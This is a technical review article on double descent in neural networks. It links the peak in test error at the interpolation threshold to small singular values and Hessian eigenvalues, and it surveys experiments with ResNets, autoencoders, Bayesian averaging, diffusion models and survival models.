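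The old inputs never vanish completely. If the weight on an input halves with each step, an input from ten steps ago still contributes about a millionth as much variance as the latest one. Moakher and colleagues call the matrix low-rank because such small values decay to zero in numerical computation. An exact pseudo-inverse would count the directions with these small values in full, and their small singular values would amplify noise. The peak is therefore missing partly because the ridge penalty or rounding suppresses them.

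## Evidence from neural networks

Training a neural network changes the features in its hidden layers as well as the final linear layer, so there is no fixed design matrix whose singular values we could compute in advance. We therefore need experiments to test whether the linear explanation carries over. A peak in test error at the size where the network can just fit its training data would support it, and finding something like a tiny singular value at the same size would support it more strongly.

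### Peaks over model size, training time and data

In the 2018 paper that named double descent, Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, using squared loss and ten outputs, one for each digit. With H hidden units, such a network has 795H + 10 parameters. The test error peaked near nK = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, where n is the number of training images and K is the number of outputs. A linear model with K outputs also has nK parameters at its interpolation threshold, because it has K coefficients for each of n features.

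Double descent curves are hard to obtain with neural networks because small networks often settle on poor solutions, so training error can rise with network size. To avoid this, Belkin and colleagues started each network below the interpolation threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one. When they started every network from random weights instead, the results varied much more between runs, but the peak in test error was still visible.

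Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found peaks in test error in larger architectures. They varied the layer widths of ResNet18s (standard 18-layer image classifiers), five-layer convolutional networks, and transformers that translate between languages. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and in some runs switched up to 20% of the training labels to a random wrong class. The training loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The ResNets typically trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

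With label noise, the test error of the ResNets peaked near the width at which the training error reached zero. Without label noise, the test error of ResNets on CIFAR-10 only plateaued there, but the translation models and both kinds of classifier on CIFAR-100 still had a peak. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is misspecification, which also produces a peak in linear regression without label noise.

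Label noise also moved the peak towards larger models, because a network that trains for a limited time needs more capacity to fit wrong labels than right ones. In linear regression, noise raises the peak but does not move it, since the threshold depends only on the rank of X. Random crops and flips of the training images also moved the peak towards larger models, because they give the network more to fit.

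Nakkiran and colleagues replace the parameter count p with the "effective model complexity", the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. For random features models, this is the number of features. They conjecture that a larger model or longer training can raise the test error only when the effective model complexity is close to the number of training samples n. The conjecture is informal because they have no rule for how close the two numbers must be.

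Longer training raises the effective complexity, so under the conjecture, test error can peak during a single run. The test error of a wide ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again. None of the runs without added noise had such a peak. Linear regression can produce a similar curve for a different reason. Gradient descent fits the directions with large singular values first, and the error along each direction can fall as the fit picks up signal and then rise as it picks up noise. The sum of these errors over many directions can have more than one dip, even if no singular value is tiny.

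Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 samples also raised the test loss for translation models of certain sizes, because the larger dataset moved the peak to those sizes.

The remedies for the peak in networks resemble those for linear models. Nakkiran and colleagues combined the votes of five ResNets, each trained with a different random draw of label noise, which reduced test error most near the threshold. Stopping training when test error was lowest removed most of the peaks, but not those of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise. These results show that the peak in networks behaves like the linear one, but they do not identify its mechanism, which Nakkiran and colleagues call an open question.

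### A design matrix for trained networks

Changing a trained network's parameters by a small vector δ changes its outputs on the training data by approximately Jδ. The Kn × p matrix J has one column for each parameter and one row for each output on each sample. In linear regression with one output, J is the design matrix X.

For squared loss, the Hessian of the training loss (its matrix of second derivatives) is JᵀJ/n plus a term that depends on the training residuals. When the network fits its data exactly, that term is zero, and the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are the nonzero squared singular values of J divided by n. J is square at p = Kn, where Belkin and colleagues saw the peak.

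Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, linked the Hessian to the test loss. They compared the loss on a new sample before and after adding that sample to the training data, and estimated the difference to first order. The average loss before adding the sample is the test loss, so

test loss ≈ (average loss on a new sample after training on it) + trace(H⁻¹C)/(n + 1).

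Here H is the Hessian, and C is the average of ggᵀ over new samples, where g is the gradient of the loss on the sample. In linear regression with isotropic inputs, the last term is about σ² times the sum of 1/s² when that sum is small, which is the same noise amplification as before. For a network with one output, the last term is at least a constant divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of H, so the test loss must be large wherever that eigenvalue is close to zero.

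Singh and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue reaches zero by assuming that the gradients of the output for different samples are independent and light-tailed at the start of training. They also assume that training changes the smallest eigenvalue by at most a constant factor. It then follows from random matrix theory that the divergence occurs at a fixed ratio of p to n, normally p ≈ n. The second assumption is more restrictive, because it limits how far the learned features can differ from the initial ones in their weakest direction. A check on a small network supported this assumption.

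The first-order estimate is least accurate at the peak. In linear regression with n ≥ p, adding a sample x to the training data multiplies the residual on x by 1/(1 + q), where q = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. The first-order approximation is 1 − q, which is accurate only when q is small, but q is often large near the threshold. The bound is therefore better evidence for the peak's location than for its height.

Singh and colleagues avoided this approximation by computing the full Hessian of two-layer and three-layer networks, trained with squared loss on MNIST1D, a smaller but harder variant of MNIST. They computed it in double precision, which limited them to networks with a few thousand parameters. In both cases, the test loss peaked near p = Kn, where the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian also dropped towards zero. This is the closest match so far to the small singular values in linear regression,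 but the networks were small, and the study did not remove either effect to see whether the other would remain.

### Cross-entropy changes the picture

With cross-entropy, Singh and colleagues found the peak in the test loss near p = n instead of Kn. The rank of the Hessian would suggest a peak near (K − 1)n, because the K probabilities for each sample sum to 1, which leaves K − 1 of them free. But the curvature of cross-entropy also depends on the predictions, and it is zero once the network gives one class a probability of 1. The whole Hessian therefore shrinks to zero as the network comes to fit its labels perfectly.

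Singh and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on cross-entropy loss for 40,000 epochs. Near p = n, all the Hessian's eigenvalues collapsed, including the largest. The test loss became very large, but the classification error had only a slight bump. In linear regression, only a few directions are weak at the threshold, and the data measure the rest well. Larger networks can also fit their labels, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the extra parameters prevent or slow convergence to points where the loss is this flat. They don't settle this, so the linear mechanism explains the peak less completely for cross-entropy than for squared loss.

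### Autoencoders that peak without label noise

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied networks small enough to inspect. Each input has 10,000 features, and each feature is zero with probability 0.999, so about ten are active at a time. The network compresses the input x to m numbers and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is an m × 10,000 matrix, b is a vector of constants, and m is 2 in the main experiments. The target is the input itself, so there is no label noise, but two numbers cannot store 10,000 features, and the unavoidable reconstruction error acts as noise.

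With few training samples, the network memorizes them by placing them at the corners of a regular polygon in its two-dimensional hidden space. With many samples, it represents five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignores the others. The test loss, averaged over four random datasets of each size, has a bump at the transition from memorizing samples to representing features. Bumps also appeared in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

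Parameter counting does not predict the location of this bump. With m = 2 the network has 30,000 parameters and each sample has 10,000 outputs, so p = Kn at three samples, but the transition happens between roughly 700 and 5,000 samples. A likely reason is that ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Nearly all the target values are zero, and to match one of them the input to the ReLU only has to be negative, which is much easier than matching an exact value. For a similar reason, the linear support vector machine passes n = p without a peak.

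Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found that the transition depends on how many times each feature appears. Networks trained on data of very different sparsity all began to represent features once each feature had appeared about ten times, and changing the weight decay did not move the transition. In his runs, the norm of the weights grew up to the transition and then fell, much as the norm of the minimum-norm estimate peaks at the interpolation threshold.

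Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, repeated the autoencoder experiment of Henighan and colleagues with a different loss function and architecture and still found double descent. His test loss went as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original, and neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could find the cause of the difference. The autoencoder results are good evidence that misfit alone can produce a peak in a trained network. They provide little evidence about singular values, because Henighan and colleagues did not measure the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

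### One fit or an average over many

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) investigated how much of the peak comes from relying on a single fitted network. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with either 20% or 100% of the labels drawn at random. For ordinary training, they ran stochastic gradient descent without regularization from eight random starts per width.

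They compared this with an approximation to Bayesian prediction, which averages over all parameter settings, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it fits the data. To approximate the average, they added random noise of a calibrated size to every gradient step, so that the parameters kept moving among plausible settings instead of settling on one. For each width, they ran eight chains of 200,000 steps each, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. They discarded the first half of each chain and averaged ten sets of predicted probabilities from the second half.

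When all labels are random, the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 1/10, for a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. The SGD networks did worst at width 14, where their average test loss was 8.659 nats. This means they typically gave the test label a probability of about 1 in 5,800, so they were very confident in predictions that had no basis. The Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303 nats at the same width.

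A network of width 14 has about 76,000 parameters, which is 1.5 times the number of samples and far below Kn = 500,000. This fits the finding by Singh and colleagues that the peak lies near n for cross-entropy. The check is rough because the experiment's neighbouring widths, 10 and 20, have about 39,000 and 154,000 parameters. With 20% random labels, the SGD loss also peaked near the threshold, but the Bayesian average had no pronounced peak.

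Cheng and Spiegel attribute much of the peak to a gap between the maximum-likelihood fit and the Bayesian prediction. This gap is one of four terms in their upper bound on the test loss. In linear regression, their explanation is equivalent to the variance explanation. If each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with variance ‖β‖²/p, the Bayesian prediction is that of ridge regression with the best penalty, which removes the peak. Fully random labels correspond to β = 0, where all the excess error is amplified noise.

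The experiment therefore expresses the variance account in terms that apply to networks, rather than offering a competing explanation. It does not test the role of the singular values, because any explanation in which a single fit reacts too strongly to noisy labels predicts the same result.

The Bayesian average also differs from ordinary training in two ways, because it averages and because its prior discourages large weights. To isolate the effect of averaging, Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predictions of separate SGD runs. With 20% random labels, the peak in classification error disappeared when they averaged 32 or more runs. With fully random labels, averaging 16 runs made the peak in cross-entropy smaller but did not remove it. The runs used the same images and labels and differed only in their initial weights and batch order. Averaging over initial weights also helps in random-features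 theory, where every diverging term involves the random features.

Cheng and Spiegel found that doubling the length of the chains, with or without halving the step size, changed the loss of the Bayesian average by at most 0.019 nats at the widths they checked. They acknowledge that this does not prove the chains had converged to the true Bayesian distribution.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, the network sees an image with random noise added and predicts that noise, usually under squared loss. This is regression with one output per pixel. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied the case where each of n images comes with m fixed draws of noise in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*.

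Urfin and colleagues derived the test loss for a random-features version of the model in the limit of large n, p and image dimension d. The loss peaks at p = nm. With p features and d outputs, the model has pd trained coefficients, and the training data impose nmd conditions, so the peak follows the Kn rule. They also trained U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image generation, on 32 × 32 grayscale photographs of faces. With n = 2,048 images and m = 8 noise draws per image, nmd is about 17 million, and the test loss peaked at approximately that many parameters. They do not expect the count to hold for U-Nets in general, because these networks share weights across the image and their training targets are strongly correlated.

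Beyond the peak, the variance falls as in linear regression, but the bias keeps growing, and the test loss levels off above its first minimum. This happens because the nm training points form n clusters, one around each image. The function that best predicts the noise within these clusters moves every noisy input back towards a training image, so a model that learns it reproduces its training set. Larger models approximate this function more closely and move further from the one that would generate new images. With one noise draw per image (m = 1), the random-features model has the usual second descent, with a lower loss than before the peak, but the harm from additional noise draws is already visible at m = 2.

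In practice, training draws fresh noise in every epoch, so m is the number of epochs, around 2,000 for two well-known image generators. The peak then lies at model sizes that nobody reaches. The rise towards it starts much earlier, at p ≈ n in the random-features theory, whatever m is. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training each U-Net at its best moment, the test loss fell steadily with size. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality, still peaked. They conjecture that choosing the stopping time by that measure would remove this peak. Their experiments use a single dataset and networks much smaller than current image generators.

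### Survival models

Survival models predict the time until an event such as death, using data in which some patients leave the study before the event happens. Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, trained four kinds of neural survival model without regularization on simulated data. The main setting had 3,500 patients and 200 covariates, 50 of which affected the outcome.

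| Model | Treatment of time | Test loss past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PC-Hazard | continuous | clear second descent, ending above the first minimum |
| DeepSurv | continuous | weak second descent, ending well above the first minimum |
| Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR | discrete | brief dip, then a sharp and lasting rise |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from regression to the loss function. Squared loss reaches its minimum at finite weights, but they prove that the losses of all four survival models approach their lowest values only as the weights grow without limit. In DeepSurv, for example, the training loss kept falling below the value that the true risk function would give. Past that point, extra capacity mostly exaggerated the predicted differences in risk between patients.

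Survival models have no finite exact fit, so the linear explanation of the second descent, that extra parameters allow an exact fit with a smaller norm, does not apply to them. Cross-entropy also has no finite exact fit when the model can separate the classes, which may help explain why networks trained with it become so overconfident near the threshold.

### Does the peak matter in practice?

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that double descent is neither new nor specific to deep learning. He cites Opper's early work and the tree experiments in the 2018 paper, and shows the double-descent curves of a ResNet-18 and a linear model together. The similar curves make it less plausible that the peak needs an explanation specific to deep networks, though they do not prove a common cause, as the survival and diffusion models show. For the second descent,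 he notes that larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible.

Jeffares and van der Schaar treat double descent as an edge case that researchers can isolate but practitioners seldom meet. Their main evidence is that it is generally absent from scaling studies, including those of language models by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, and of vision transformers by Zhai and colleagues in 2022. They suspect that regularization, including early stopping and the implicit effect of SGD, suppresses the peak. They consider research on double descent worthwhile when it tests general theories of learning or leads to better methods, and much less so when it explains only the curve itself.

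The early-stopping results of Nakkiran and colleagues support the regularization argument, apart from the CIFAR-100 exception. But many large models may never get near the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly, with about a million images and a thousand classes, may require around a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks of the time had. They added that the peak is narrow, so a coarse series of model sizes can miss it.

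Language models have even more data per parameter. Chinchilla (Hoffmann et al.) has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. If each token counts as a sample and the cross-entropy threshold lies near p = n, Chinchilla had about 20 times as much data as it would have at the peak. The translation models that showed a peak were far smaller and were trained on at most 200,000 sentences. The lack of a peak in scaling studies is therefore what the linear theory would predict for models this far below the threshold, with or without regularization.
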